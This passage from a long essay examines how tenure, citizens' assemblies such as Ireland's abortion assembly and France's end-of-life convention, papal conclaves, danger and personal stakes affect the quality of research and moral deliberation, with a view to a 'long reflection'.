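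Brogaard and colleagues find that economists publish fewer highly cited papers and more rarely cited ones after tenure, and conclude that they take fewer risks. This doesn't quite follow, because a change in risk-taking should raise or lower both numbers together. The pattern looks more like a general decline in quality, or in whatever citations measure.

They also found no sign that tenured economists branched out into new subjects. But their data covered only 51 economics and finance journals, so an economist who began publishing in psychology or writing books would have seemed to publish less.

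*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi et al., 2025), a much broader study that followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines, suggests that many professors do branch out. According to Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, publication rates stayed near their pre-tenure peak in ten disciplines, including physics, and fell in the others. Tripodi suggests that teams and steady funding keep laboratories productive, while people in more solitary subjects such as mathematics and sociology slow down more.

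Professors' papers became more novel over time, and their most novel papers tended to come after tenure. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* reports that about two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic within five years of tenure. But in all 15 disciplines studied, professors published more highly cited papers before tenure than after.

Tripodi and colleagues compared people at the same career age who had received tenure in different years, and also looked at researchers in places without tenure. Age is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. These comparisons may not remove the selection effect in the example above, because people often get tenure early after an early hit. Selection is harder to use as an explanation for the increase in novelty, since universities don't generally choose people for having been unadventurous.

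### Working less, ranging further

None of these groups stopped working. The Hughes investigators published more, and the laureates published about as much as before. The largest fall, among economists, was about 40% over ten years and was probably partly due to regression to the mean. Moral inquiry, like mathematics, needs no laboratory, so people in a long reflection might slow down as mathematicians do. If security made everyone work at 60% of their previous rate, work that used to take three years would take five, which would matter little with centuries available.

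More encouragingly, secure researchers more often moved to unfamiliar subjects, and the laureates moved to less popular ones. Larks and Dai had feared that people without competitive pressure would instead settle into whatever was fashionable or comfortable. Economists are the only group in which researchers looked for greater exploration and did not find it.

Highly cited work became more common only among the Hughes investigators, who had both the freedom to fail and a reason to succeed. Tenure gives people that freedom but much less incentive to succeed. This pattern fits Manso's theory, but differences in money and selection could also explain it. A fall in citations also doesn't necessarily mean worse work. A tenured philosopher who leaves a fashionable debate for a neglected one may lose most of their readers while contributing more to the inquiry. Judging quality would require reading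 the work, which none of these studies did on any scale.

### Lifting pressure late

All these people had spent years under competitive pressure before it eased. Competition had selected them for ability and willingness to work hard, and it had also trained them. A mathematician who has had flawed proofs rejected learns to look for errors before submitting, and probably keeps the habit after winning a medal. Someone whose work has never been refereed may not develop that habit.

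The studies are therefore most informative about the first generation of a long reflection. Later generations would have grown up sheltered and learned from teachers who had too. Good habits might survive as a tradition or slowly disappear, as Dai feared, and following tenured professors for ten years cannot show which would happen.

People who inherited enough money never to need a job are a closer match, though nobody chose them for a study. Henry Cavendish, an English aristocrat, measured the density of the Earth very accurately in the 1790s. He also discovered important laws of electricity but left them in his notebooks, where James Clerk Maxwell found them about a century later, after others had made the same discoveries. Cavendish shows that someone can do brilliant work without needing money or wanting much recognition. But his father was also a scientist, and most rich heirs of his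 time discovered nothing.

A long reflection could try to give every generation the same path as the scientists, with some years of demanding criticism followed by security for life. This works in mathematics partly because an examiner who dislikes a proof still has to accept it if it is valid. An examiner in ethics could fail students for disagreeing, and the people who reached security would then be the ones least likely to use it to challenge accepted views.

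## Deadlines and real decisions in citizens' assemblies

Tenure and prizes relieve pressure on people who have spent years under it, whereas a citizens' assembly puts pressure on people who may never have thought hard about a moral question. It gives them a deadline and tells them that their answer may affect the law. This could make them more careful, but it could also make them settle for the view most members already hold, or turn them into campaigners.

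Unlike a deliberative poll, an assembly meets over several months, votes on recommendations and delivers a report to the government or parliament that requested it. Between meetings, its members can read, argue with their families and think of new questions.

### Ireland and abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. The amendment, which Carolan (2017) quotes in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's. Abortion was illegal in nearly all cases, and only another referendum could change that. In 2016 parliament referred the question to a citizens' assembly.

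According to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2017), the assembly consisted of 99 randomly chosen citizens and its chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. It met between 15 October 2016 and 23 April 2017 and spent five weekends on abortion. Members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion* reports that they also heard from women the law had affected. On the last weekend they voted by ballot.

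| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should the Eighth Amendment stay as it is? | 87% said no |
| Should the constitution drop it, or replace or amend it? | 56% said replace or amend |
| What should take its place? | 57% wanted a clause letting parliament make the law |
| Should abortion be legal without restriction as to reasons? | 64% said yes |

Members were almost evenly split on how late in pregnancy the last of these should apply, with 48% choosing 12 weeks and 44% choosing 22.

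A parliamentary committee then spent three months reviewing the assembly's work. Its main conclusion, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017), was that the article should be removed. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to replace it with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion. Since January 2019 abortion has been legal on request up to 12 weeks.

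The assembly and the voters reached similar majorities, so five weekends of discussion had evidently not led the members to a conclusion the public would reject. This doesn't show that they were right, since 66.9% of voters had approved the Eighth Amendment in 1983, almost the same majority as later removed it. Opponents also disputed the assembly's fairness. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* quotes the Pro Life Campaign, which called the assembly a "farce" and accused it of having become a campaigning body.

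Six years later, voters disagreed with another assembly. Its 99 citizens had recommended in 2021 that the constitution should protect families not based on marriage and replace a clause about women's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to support care. On 8 March 2024, voters rejected the family amendment by 67.7% to 32.3% and the care amendment by 73.9% to 26.1%.

The voters were not voting on what the members had proposed, so the result does not show that the members' views had diverged from the public's. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but under the government's wording the state would only "strive" to do so. Some disability campaigners opposed it for that reason. The government had also chosen International Women's Day for the vote and rushed the bills through parliament in January. The politicians' later deadline may therefore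 have done more damage than the assembly's own.

### France and the end of life

The French convention on the end of life had more time. In 2022 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, asked whether the rules on care for dying people suited every situation or needed to change. According to the convention's final report, published by France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), 184 citizens worked on this question for 27 days, in nine sessions between 9 December 2022 and 2 April 2023.

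The first two sessions were for learning, the next four for deliberation and the last three for writing. Members heard from religious leaders, doctors, nurses, philosophers and witnesses from countries where assisted dying was legal. They talked in groups of 2, 10, 30 and 60 as well as in full debates, and fact-checkers answered their questions during sessions. Many visited palliative care units on their own initiative. Members were recruited by phone, and people who accept such an invitation are probably more willing than most to put in this much effort. Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro found in *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023)* that the members matched the population well by sex, age and region, but included too many well-educated and better-off people.

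Nearly all members (97%) wanted better end-of-life care, but they disagreed about whether doctors should be able to help people to die. They voted twice, a month apart, and the votes show how further deliberation affected this disagreement. Vie publique's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) gives the attendance at the first vote, and Le Quotidien du Médecin compares the results.

| | 19 February 2023 | 19 March 2023 |
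|---|---|---|
| Members voting | 167 | 164 |
| For allowing assisted dying | 75% (about 125 people) | 75.6% (124) |
| Against | 19% (about 32) | 23% (38) |
| Neither | about 6% (10) | 1.2% (2) |

The number in favour hardly changed, while the undecided almost disappeared and the opposition grew by about six. If more or less the same people attended both times, the extra month mainly helped hesitant members make up their minds, and most of them decided against the majority. If an approaching deadline pushed people to conform, we would expect the opposite. But the number of people is small, and switches in both directions could have cancelled out.

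Four foreign specialists in deliberation served as guarantors of the process, to see that the debate was fair. In their final report (Collège des garants, 2023), they noted that several members changed their minds. They also found that voting fairly early made the different camps visible, which led members to produce more arguments. The guarantors had expected that members should argue for as long as possible before voting. An intermediate vote may therefore sharpen a discussion, as long as people can keep talking afterwards.

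The prospect of real consequences also gave members a reason to manipulate the process. According to the guarantors, a minority tried to do so and used sceptical journalists to help them, but the guarantors thought that the procedures withstood this.

### Running out of time

Twenty-seven days is long for a citizens' assembly, but this one still felt rushed. The original timetable put the three writing sessions on successive weekends in March. In *Avis N°2* (2023), issued on 28 February, the guarantors warned that weekly sessions would make it very difficult for more than 180 people to write a report together, especially with strikes threatening to disrupt them. The organisers spread the sessions out and finished two weeks later than planned. The guarantors later judged that the weekly pace would not have allowed a report of the same quality.

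In the report's acknowledgements, the members thank one another for staying respectful despite tiredness and a hellish pace (*cadences infernales*). One young member wrote that he was proud of the experience but frustrated that the group had sometimes not listened to him or had not gone far enough. Most of the published comments are much warmer, as one would expect in an official report. The guarantors, too, wanted more depth, and thought it would have been better to hold fewer votes and take more time over the wording. Some results were hard to interpret because opponents of assisted dying could vote on how it should work, abstain, or record their opposition again.

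They also wondered whether more moral philosophers should have argued in front of the members, to push the ethical reasoning further. But they also noted that it isn't obvious why citizens chosen by lot should have to reason more deeply than voters or members of parliament. That objection seems fair for a law on assisted dying, but it would hardly apply to a long reflection.

The two weeks that the organisers added improved the writing, and they are the closest thing here to a test of more time. It is harder to say whether more time would have improved the members' moral judgement. CRÉDOC's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), which draws on a survey of the members, concludes that opinions do not become fixed when citizens have time to understand a subject. But there was no shorter convention with the same members to compare it with.

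### Constitutions and crises

Citizens' assemblies deliberate in fairly calm conditions because their organisers arrange them, but people who write constitutions usually lack such conditions. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, surveyed constitution-making in Europe and North America from the 1780s onwards and found that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis, such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the collapse of a regime.

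He drew two paradoxes from this. A constitution is meant to last indefinitely and will bind people who aren't yet born, so those writing it should be calm, impartial and far-sighted. But people usually demand one in turbulent times, when they are angry or afraid and can back their demands with troops or crowds. In Paris in 1789, radicals insisted on roll-call votes so they could circulate the names of their opponents. Some members voted against their convictions out of fear.

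Elster's other paradox is that if people wait for quieter times to write a constitution, nobody feels a need to agree. Each side can hold out for what it wants, because another year without a constitution does it very little harm. He gave Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992 as examples of reform that made no progress for lack of urgency.

Yet Poland adopted a constitution in 1997, two years after Elster wrote, without any great crisis. Elster also mentioned Sweden, which replaced its constitution in 1974 in entirely undramatic circumstances, after two commissions had worked on it for nearly twenty years. Calm therefore seems to make agreement slow, and perhaps rare, but not impossible. Even a twenty-year process, though long for a government, would take up very little of a long reflection.

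His practical advice aims to keep the useful part of a crisis without the harmful part. A constitutional assembly should have a time limit, so that no group can get its way by stalling. It should meet away from big cities and soldiers. It should hold some discussions in private, where people can change their minds without embarrassment, and others in public, where they have to appeal to the common good. If possible, the constitution should take effect only some time after it is adopted, when its drafters can no longer be sure whom it will favour.

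### Locking the doors

Papal elections have involved harsher pressure. After Pope Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals met at Viterbo, north of Rome, and failed to choose a successor for nearly three years. The townspeople eventually locked them in, cut their food and, according to tradition, also removed the roof. The cardinals then elected Gregory X, whose rules of 1274 required cardinals to live together in a locked room during future elections. After three days they would get only one dish at each meal, and after five more days only bread, water and wine.

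Later popes suspended the rules and then restored them, which makes a rough before-and-after comparison possible.

| Election | Rules in force? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent V, 1276 | Yes | About a day |
| Adrian V, 1276 | Yes | About nine days |
| Nicholas III, 1277 | No | About six months |
| Nicholas IV, 1288 | No | Over ten months |
| Celestine V, 1294 | No | Over two years |
| Boniface VIII, 1294 | Yes | About a day |

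(The times without the rules run from the previous pope's death.) Seclusion and hunger didn't always produce a quick decision. Two elections in the early fourteenth century took many months even though the rules were back in force. But on the whole the cardinals decided much faster when they were locked in.

There is no sign that the cardinals chose better popes when they chose faster. Boniface VIII, elected in a day, quarrelled so bitterly with the king of France that the king's men seized him in his own palace, and Dante wrote that a place in hell awaited him. Gregory X, whose election took nearly three years, was one of the more respected popes of the century. But Celestine V, also elected after a very long vacancy, resigned after five months, so a slow election didn't guarantee a good choice either. Hunger gives cardinals an added reason to agree on someone, whether or not he is the right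 person.

Choosing a pope is also a poor model for most moral questions. The Church needed one pope, and a mediocre one was arguably better than none, whereas nobody urgently needs a single theory of value.

### Hurrying and pausing in the laboratory

Experiments on negotiation suggest how time pressure harms decisions. In 2003 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu reported two experiments in which negotiators worked under either mild or acute time pressure. Those under acute pressure relied more on stereotypes about the other side and were less likely to give up the mistaken assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss. They reached worse deals as a result.

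Suppose Marie and Paul are negotiating over a law on assisted dying. Marie cares most that patients can die at home, and Paul cares most that doctors can refuse to take part. Each values winning their main issue at 8 points and winning the other at 2. If they assume they are opposed on everything and meet halfway on both issues, each gets 4 + 1 = 5 points. If they find out what the other really wants, each can concede the minor issue and get 8. If a deadline makes them meet halfway before they find this out, each gets 3 fewer points.

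Participants in such experiments have minutes rather than months, and they are bargaining over interests, not trying to find out what is right. But the habits De Dreu found, falling back on stereotypes and failing to revise a false belief, would be at least as harmful in moral argument. A deadline four months away probably does little to encourage these habits until the last few weeks.

If hurrying makes people less open-minded, a pause might make them more so. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested this in 2015 with professional philosophers and other academics. In one question, about a disease that threatens 600 people, some participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. Others saw the same options described by the number who would die. Participants also judged versions of the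 trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by killing one, and the order of the versions varied.

The wording and the order should have made no difference, but they affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. Some participants had to wait before answering and were told to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects.

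A short pause in an online survey is a poor substitute for a long reflection, so its failure to help would not be very worrying by itself. It is more troubling that many of the philosophers had already had years to think. Those who said they were experts on these questions, or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand, were no less affected. Thinking alone for longer evidently doesn't prevent this mistake, at least for puzzles of this kind. Someone else could have caught it by asking the question the other way round. Extra time is probably more useful when people spend it with those who disagree with them, or on checks designed to expose such mistakes.

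### Reporting and settling

The cardinals could not leave until they had settled the question, whereas the French members only had to report by a certain date. Distinguishing these two requirements resolves much of the disagreement about deadlines.

A reporting deadline makes people write down what they think and why, including where they still disagree. The French report records 65 agreed proposals on care, the majority's support for assisted dying, the minority's arguments, and 19 models for who should have access. One opponent thanked the organisers for leaving her side half the space. The members wrote that they had not sought consensus and described the report as a stage in a debate that was still open. Their chair, Claire Thoury, told them that politicians would decide and that the convention's job was to inform that decision, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

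The guarantors feared that the work might end in "a sort of refusal to decide", because with so many models and votes it was hard to tell what the majority wanted. A group that never has to reach a decision can list the options on its hardest questions without choosing between them.

In this case others did decide, but it took them more than three years. President Macron received the report on 3 April 2023 and, in his *Discours d'Emmanuel Macron, Président de la République*, called it the end of a first stage and the beginning of a second. A bill was before parliament when he dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and work had to start again. Parliament finally adopted the law in mid-July 2026, as RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026) reports. The Constitutional Council upheld it on 14 August with three reservations, and Macron signed it four days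 later. It still needs decrees before anyone can use it. In *Lois sur la fin de vie*, Lombard (2026) expects this law and a companion law on palliative care to come into operation in 2027.

The law adopts one of the convention's less popular options. As 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) explains, patients must normally take the lethal substance themselves, and a doctor or nurse may give it only if they are physically unable to. In the convention, 28% voted for this arrangement, while 40% wanted patients to choose freely between the two methods. Because the members recorded the less popular option and the reasons for it, parliament could take it up three years later. If they had been required to choose a single model by 2 April, they might have left this one out.

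The three years of delay harmed patients, not members of the convention or of parliament. In Ireland, too, delay affected people outside the deliberation: tens of thousands of women travelled to Britain for abortions while the Eighth Amendment was in force. When delay hurts other people, those deliberating can take their time and feel little need to finish. This is a good reason to settle some questions provisionally, even during a long reflection. Waiting 10,000 years for a complete theory of value is also a decision about how to treat any animals or poor people who are suffering now.

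Ireland settled its abortion law while leaving the question open. The 1983 amendment had written one answer into the constitution, where it stayed for 35 years. The 2018 amendment gave the matter to parliament, as the assembly had recommended, instead of writing in the opposite answer. A later majority can therefore make the law stricter or looser without another referendum.

South Africa set firm deadlines for writing its constitution but left room for correction. An interim constitution gave the parliament elected in 1994 two years to write a permanent one, and it finished with a day to spare. The Constitutional Court then checked the text against principles the parties had agreed beforehand and sent it back because parts of it did not comply. The court approved a revised version in December 1996. Jackson, in *What's in a name?*, doubts that countries coming out of conflict can make a lasting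 constitution in a single step, and South Africa's staged process meant that it did not have to.

The case for regular reporting deadlines in a long reflection is therefore fairly strong. Deadlines keep a group from stalling, and the reports give outsiders something to criticise and show whether opinions are still changing. The case for a deadline for settling the deepest questions is much weaker, because leaving them open for another century does little harm (when to stop altogether is a separate problem). But a report does little good if nobody has to answer it. The French guarantors twice urged the government to account for what it had done with the members' work. According to CESE's *Clôture de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2024), the members met for a final session in April 2024, more than a year after they had finished writing.

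## Danger, high stakes and moral judgement

The members of the French convention had a deadline, but most had little to lose personally if they answered badly. Larks's case for keeping competitive pressure suggests that this was a weakness, because people who suffer for their mistakes have more reason to think clearly.

A person can have something to lose in several ways. Suppose a town councillor has to decide whether refugees may settle in her town. An epidemic may threaten her whatever she decides. She may own houses near the proposed site, so her decision affects her wealth. She may also have to explain her vote at a public meeting. Each of these could change her mind, and not necessarily in the same direction.

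### Safety and concern for outsiders

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that danger narrows people's moral concern. They compare hostility towards outsiders with the armour of water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour uses energy and slows them down. Similarly, they think, people who grow up with signs of danger from other groups, such as infectious disease, raids or fights over scarce food, tend to develop a morality that favours their own group. Where these signs are absent, people can develop an inclusive morality, in which a person's moral standing does not depend on race or nationality.

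A group that attacks every stranger loses trade, marriage partners and allies. Groups that could adjust to their surroundings would therefore have done better than groups that were always hostile.

If this is right, inclusive morality is a "luxury good", which becomes widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe and prosperous. Buchanan and Powell point out that the campaign against slavery succeeded in a Britain that was richer and safer than ever before, and that racism and xenophobia tend to increase in severe recessions. They don't think safety is enough, because the abolitionists also needed printing presses, a literate public, and a government that responded to public opinion. Old norms can also outlast the dangers that produced them. Herders in the American South once had to defend their animals where there were no police, and their descendants kept a code of violent honour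 long after the police arrived.

Some cases are awkward for Buchanan and Powell's claim. Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of the fifth century BC, lived among states that were constantly at war, yet he taught that people should care about other families and states as much as their own. But the claim is about which values spread and last, and Mozi's school disappeared within a few centuries. Danger may sometimes prompt a person to think of an inclusive idea that only safer people will adopt.

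A common danger can also lead a country to show more concern for some of its people and less for those who resemble the enemy. In June 1941, as the United States armed itself, President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in the defence industry. Eight months later he authorised the internment of Japanese Americans.

The most important part of the theory for a long reflection may be that people respond to the danger they perceive. Buchanan and Powell warn that powerful people may have an interest in spreading false beliefs about threats. If one community wrongly thinks another is hostile and starts to arm, the other has a real reason to arm too. Existential security, as Ord defines it, concerns the actual risk of catastrophe, so a world could achieve it even if many of its people were still afraid.

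### Comparing countries

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel have used surveys from dozens of countries to study how security affects values. They found that people in poor and insecure countries tend to put order and economic survival first and to distrust outsiders, while more people in rich and safe countries value self-expression and tolerate those who are different.

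Inglehart's explanation was that people most want what is scarce, and that their basic values form before adulthood. If so, a country that becomes safer should change mainly as one generation replaces another. In Western Europe in 1970, the oldest respondents who put economic and physical security first outnumbered those who put freedom and participation first by more than ten to one. The youngest were about evenly divided. Later surveys found that the younger generations had not adopted their grandparents' priorities as they aged, so the difference was not just youthful idealism. But they had also received more schooling, which may have changed their values.

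In a similar comparison, psychologists surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations to measure how strictly each country enforces its social norms. After controlling for national wealth, strictness was correlated with food shortages (r = 0.52), natural disasters (0.47) and territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (0.41). People in strict nations were also less likely to sign petitions or join demonstrations. This matters because a long reflection needs people willing to disagree in public and others willing to tolerate them.

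The pattern has exceptions. Strictness scores ranged from 1.6 to 12.3, and Ukraine had the lowest, despite the famine of the 1930s and the German occupation. Israel, which has fought several wars, scored only 3.1. Peaceful, wealthy Norway scored 9.5, higher than Japan. The samples were not representative (Ukraine's was 184 people in Odessa), but even a correlation of 0.41 means that territorial threats account for only about 17% of the variation in strictness that wealth leaves unexplained.

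It is also hard to tell what causes what. Danger may make a society strict, but strict governments may also start more conflicts. The strongest correlation was with population density in 1500 (0.77), which today's norms cannot have caused. But something else could have caused both the density and the strict norms, such as rice farming, which can feed a dense population and requires neighbours to coordinate their use of water. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so the 33 nations provide fewer than 33 independent tests.

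The collapse of the Soviet Union is somewhat better evidence, because security fell within a few years. Surveys in the 1990s found that Russians had moved back towards survival values. But they had lost their political system and official ideology as well as their savings, so we still can't isolate the effect of insecurity.

### Reminding people of death

Experiments can, at least in principle, isolate the effect of danger. Researchers can't ethically put people in serious danger, but they can make them think about dying. According to terror management theory, people cling to their culture's values to cope with the knowledge that they will die. In a well-known experiment published in 1994, Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one.

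*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat this with more than 2,200 people at 21 American laboratories. About half the laboratories designed their own version, and the others followed a procedure developed with advice from several of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen person who had thought about death would be more pro-American than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 52% of the time.

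Defenders of the theory objected that the analysis included laboratories with too few participants, and found a significant effect when they left these out. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, therefore reanalysed the data using 45 combinations of rules about whom to include, and most of the analyses provided evidence against the effect. One of the original researchers had also objected that the laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, when Americans may have been thinking about their country in unusual ways.

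The failure probably doesn't mean participants ignored the question about death. In a study of 3,447 people, Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that such reminders do bring death to mind, though this doesn't show whether they change what people value. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some of them reflect real effects but that many individual findings may be spurious. It recommends that future replications assume a correlation of 0.18, equivalent to about 0.37 standard deviations, which is more than twice the top of the interval from the 21 laboratories.

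This removes what once looked like good experimental support for the idea that danger narrows people's values, but it doesn't refute Buchanan and Powell. Their theory is mainly about growing up among threatening outsiders, which is very different from spending a few minutes thinking about death. Real danger also doesn't always make people less generous. In 2016 the economist Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed studies of people who had lived through wars and found that those more exposed to violence tended to be more cooperative afterwards and more active in their communities. These people seemed to cooperate mainly with members of their own group, which fits Buchanan and Powell's theory fairly well.

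### Paying people to get it right

A personal stake gives someone a reason to think harder, but harder thinking may not produce better answers. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this by offering 1,236 university students in Nairobi a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for answering a question correctly. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

In one problem, students had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has the disease. Of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have the disease and 8 of these test positive. About 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so the chance is 8/103, or about 8%. Most people guess much too high because they pay too little attention to how rare the disease is. Some students received this problem, or a similar one about car accidents, with the figures given as either percentages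 or numbers of people. Others did the Wason card task or a reflection test whose questions have tempting wrong answers.

| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Rare event, as percentages | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Rare event, as numbers of people | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points |
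| Card task, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Card task, everyday setting | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points |

Only the improvement on the reflection test was statistically significant. In another task, which tested whether an irrelevant number would influence people's estimates, students took 24% longer but were influenced just as much. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students to predict the results. On average, they expected the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

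The likely explanation is that errors on the reflection test come from haste, which people can avoid by taking more care. In the other tasks, many students didn't know the right way to think about the problem, and offering them money didn't give them that knowledge. Discussion helped far more in Moshman and Geil's experiment, where most groups solved a version of the card task that nearly everyone working alone had failed. The participants and instructions were different, but such a contrast would be hard to explain if lack of effort were the main problem. Someone who has misunderstood a moral question would probably benefit more from having their reasoning criticized than from higher stakes.

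These bonuses rewarded students for being right, whereas people with a stake in a moral question usually gain from one particular answer. When the British parliament investigated the slave trade around 1790, West Indian planters knew far more about plantations than most members did, but they also had an interest in making plantations sound humane. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, had a stake too, and in his autobiography of 1789 he described things that the planters left out. A long reflection would need to hear from people on both sides of such a question because of what they know, but their knowledge isn't a reason to let them decide it.

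### When a vote hardly matters

In large elections, people have almost no personal stake in how they vote. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, argue that this makes them more likely to vote for what they think is right. In their experiment, participants could vote for an option that paid them more or a more ethical one, and they chose the ethical option more often when their vote was less likely to decide the result.

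The reason is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the selfish option would pay Maya $10 more than the fair one. She cares about fairness enough to give up $4 for a fair result, and voting for it gives her a satisfaction worth $1 whatever happens. If p is the chance that her vote decides the outcome, then voting for the fair option instead of the selfish one is worth

p × (4 − 10) + 1 = 1 − 6p

to her. On a committee of three, where the other two are equally likely to vote either way, p is 1/2 and she loses $2 by voting fairly, so she votes selfishly. In a national election p is close to zero, so she votes for fairness.

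If the act of voting gave Maya no satisfaction, the value would be −6p, and she would prefer the selfish option no matter how many people were voting. The experiment therefore suggests that people get something from making an ethical choice, apart from its results. In *Voting Expressively*, Borah (2019) proposes that this is because people want to be able to interpret their own choices as moral.

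Maya has the same values in both cases, so her committee vote doesn't show what she really values just because it costs her something. It shows that fairness isn't worth $10 to her, while her vote in the national election shows which option she thinks is ethical. The national vote is more relevant to a long reflection, which mainly tries to find out what is right, though the committee vote is more useful for learning whether people would live by the answer.

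Low-stakes votes have a serious weakness, though. A voter can support a ban on child labour without asking whether the children will then go hungry, because finding out takes effort and her vote will almost certainly change nothing. With 10 billion people reflecting, nearly every vote would be like this. It would therefore make sense to put the same question to a small group, chosen by lot, whose members would have to live with the result. If the group rejected a principle that the whole world had approved, its members' reasons would help to show whether they had been selfish or had noticed a harm that nobody else had considered.

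### Explaining yourself to strangers

People can also have something to lose when they must explain their reasoning, even if their conclusion doesn't affect them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on this and found that having to justify a judgement can reduce bias, have no effect on it, or make it worse.

If people know what their audience thinks, the easiest thing is to agree with it. People who have already committed themselves to a view tend to look for ways to defend it. Lerner and Tetlock found that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain how they reached it to an audience that is well informed, wants an accurate answer and has views they don't know. Because they don't know what the audience thinks, they have to prepare for objections from any direction.

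Even this doesn't always help, because someone who has to justify a prediction about a stranger may give more weight to irrelevant details for fear of seeming careless. The right kind of audience is also uncommon in ordinary jobs, where people usually know what their boss wants to hear. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising staff in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable over more accurate information.

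Many organisations have to choose whether to judge employees by their results or by how they made their decisions. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging the process, but notes blind spots in this research. In ethics, judging by results is often impossible, because nobody can wait to see whether a theory of value turns out to be correct. An audience can still ask whether the author considered the main objections and would apply the same principle to a similar case. But authors may learn to include a paragraph on each standard objection without taking any of them seriously.

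A long reflection could create a suitable audience by choosing a panel at random from several communities after an author finished writing. The author would know from the start that a panel would question them, but not who would be on it. This would work only while the communities still disagreed. After a few centuries of growing agreement, authors could guess the views of any panel, and facing one would encourage them to conform.

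The panel should also have no power to punish people for their conclusions, or authors might give in to fear, as some members of the French assembly did in 1789.

### Are safe people's values better?

Buchanan and Powell count a more inclusive morality as progress. Most readers will probably agree, but relying on that assumption makes the argument for safety partly circular. Someone who thinks that people owe far more to their own families and nations than to strangers could accept all the evidence and conclude that comfort makes people forget their duties. We seem to need an opinion about which values are better before we can say that safety improves people's values, and the long reflection is supposed to work out which values are better.

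One solution is to compare how people think instead of what they conclude. Buchanan and Powell cite research that links hostility to outsiders with dogmatism and a fear of uncertainty. They argue that people with these traits find it harder to question their assumptions or notice when their beliefs contradict each other, which is bad for any inquiry, whatever the right answer is. But much of this evidence is correlational, and danger may also encourage some habits that careful thinkers need. In the 33-nation survey, people in nations with more restrictive everyday situations described themselves as more cautious and better at controlling their impulses.

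Another reply is that fear of outsiders usually includes a factual belief that they are dangerous. This belief may be true during a real invasion, but it would more often be false in a long reflection under existential security, and values that depended on it would then rest on a mistake. This argument doesn't assume that inclusive values are better, but it works only against hostility that comes from fear. Someone who calmly thinks that loyalty matters more than impartiality hasn't made this mistake.

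Safety can produce factual mistakes as well. In February 1933 the Oxford Union, a student debating society, voted by 275 to 153 that it would "in no circumstances" fight for its king and country. Hitler had been chancellor of Germany for ten days. Many students of that generation volunteered when war came in 1939, and few people now think they were wrong to abandon the pledge. They had adopted a principle when it required no sacrifice, without imagining the circumstances in which they would reject it. Gloor's concern that people without urgent causes may care less about suffering is similar, since they too might be forgetting something that danger or hardship would make obvious.

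However, we don't usually think people show their true values only in emergencies. If a starving person steals food from a neighbour, we don't conclude that they never cared about the neighbour. Countries write their laws of war in peacetime partly because they expect to judge badly once the fighting starts. In 1988 the United States apologised for interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War and paid each surviving internee $20,000. Before adopting a principle, a safe society could guard against the students' mistake by asking what its members would do if they were invaded or hungry, and by taking seriously the accounts of people who had been. Hypothetical questions are a poor substitute for experience, but people can think about them without being afraid.

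## How communes and monasteries keep or lose their values

Larks and Dai feared that the norms of people sheltered from competition would go astray over the generations. Communes and monasteries offer some evidence, because their members give up most competition for resources among themselves and try to pass on shared values. Some have done so for many centuries.

### Which communes last

In 2000 the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century. Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes and 6% of the secular ones still existed. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, cite an older study of 143 communes, in which 63% of the religious communes and 17% of the secular ones still existed after ten years.

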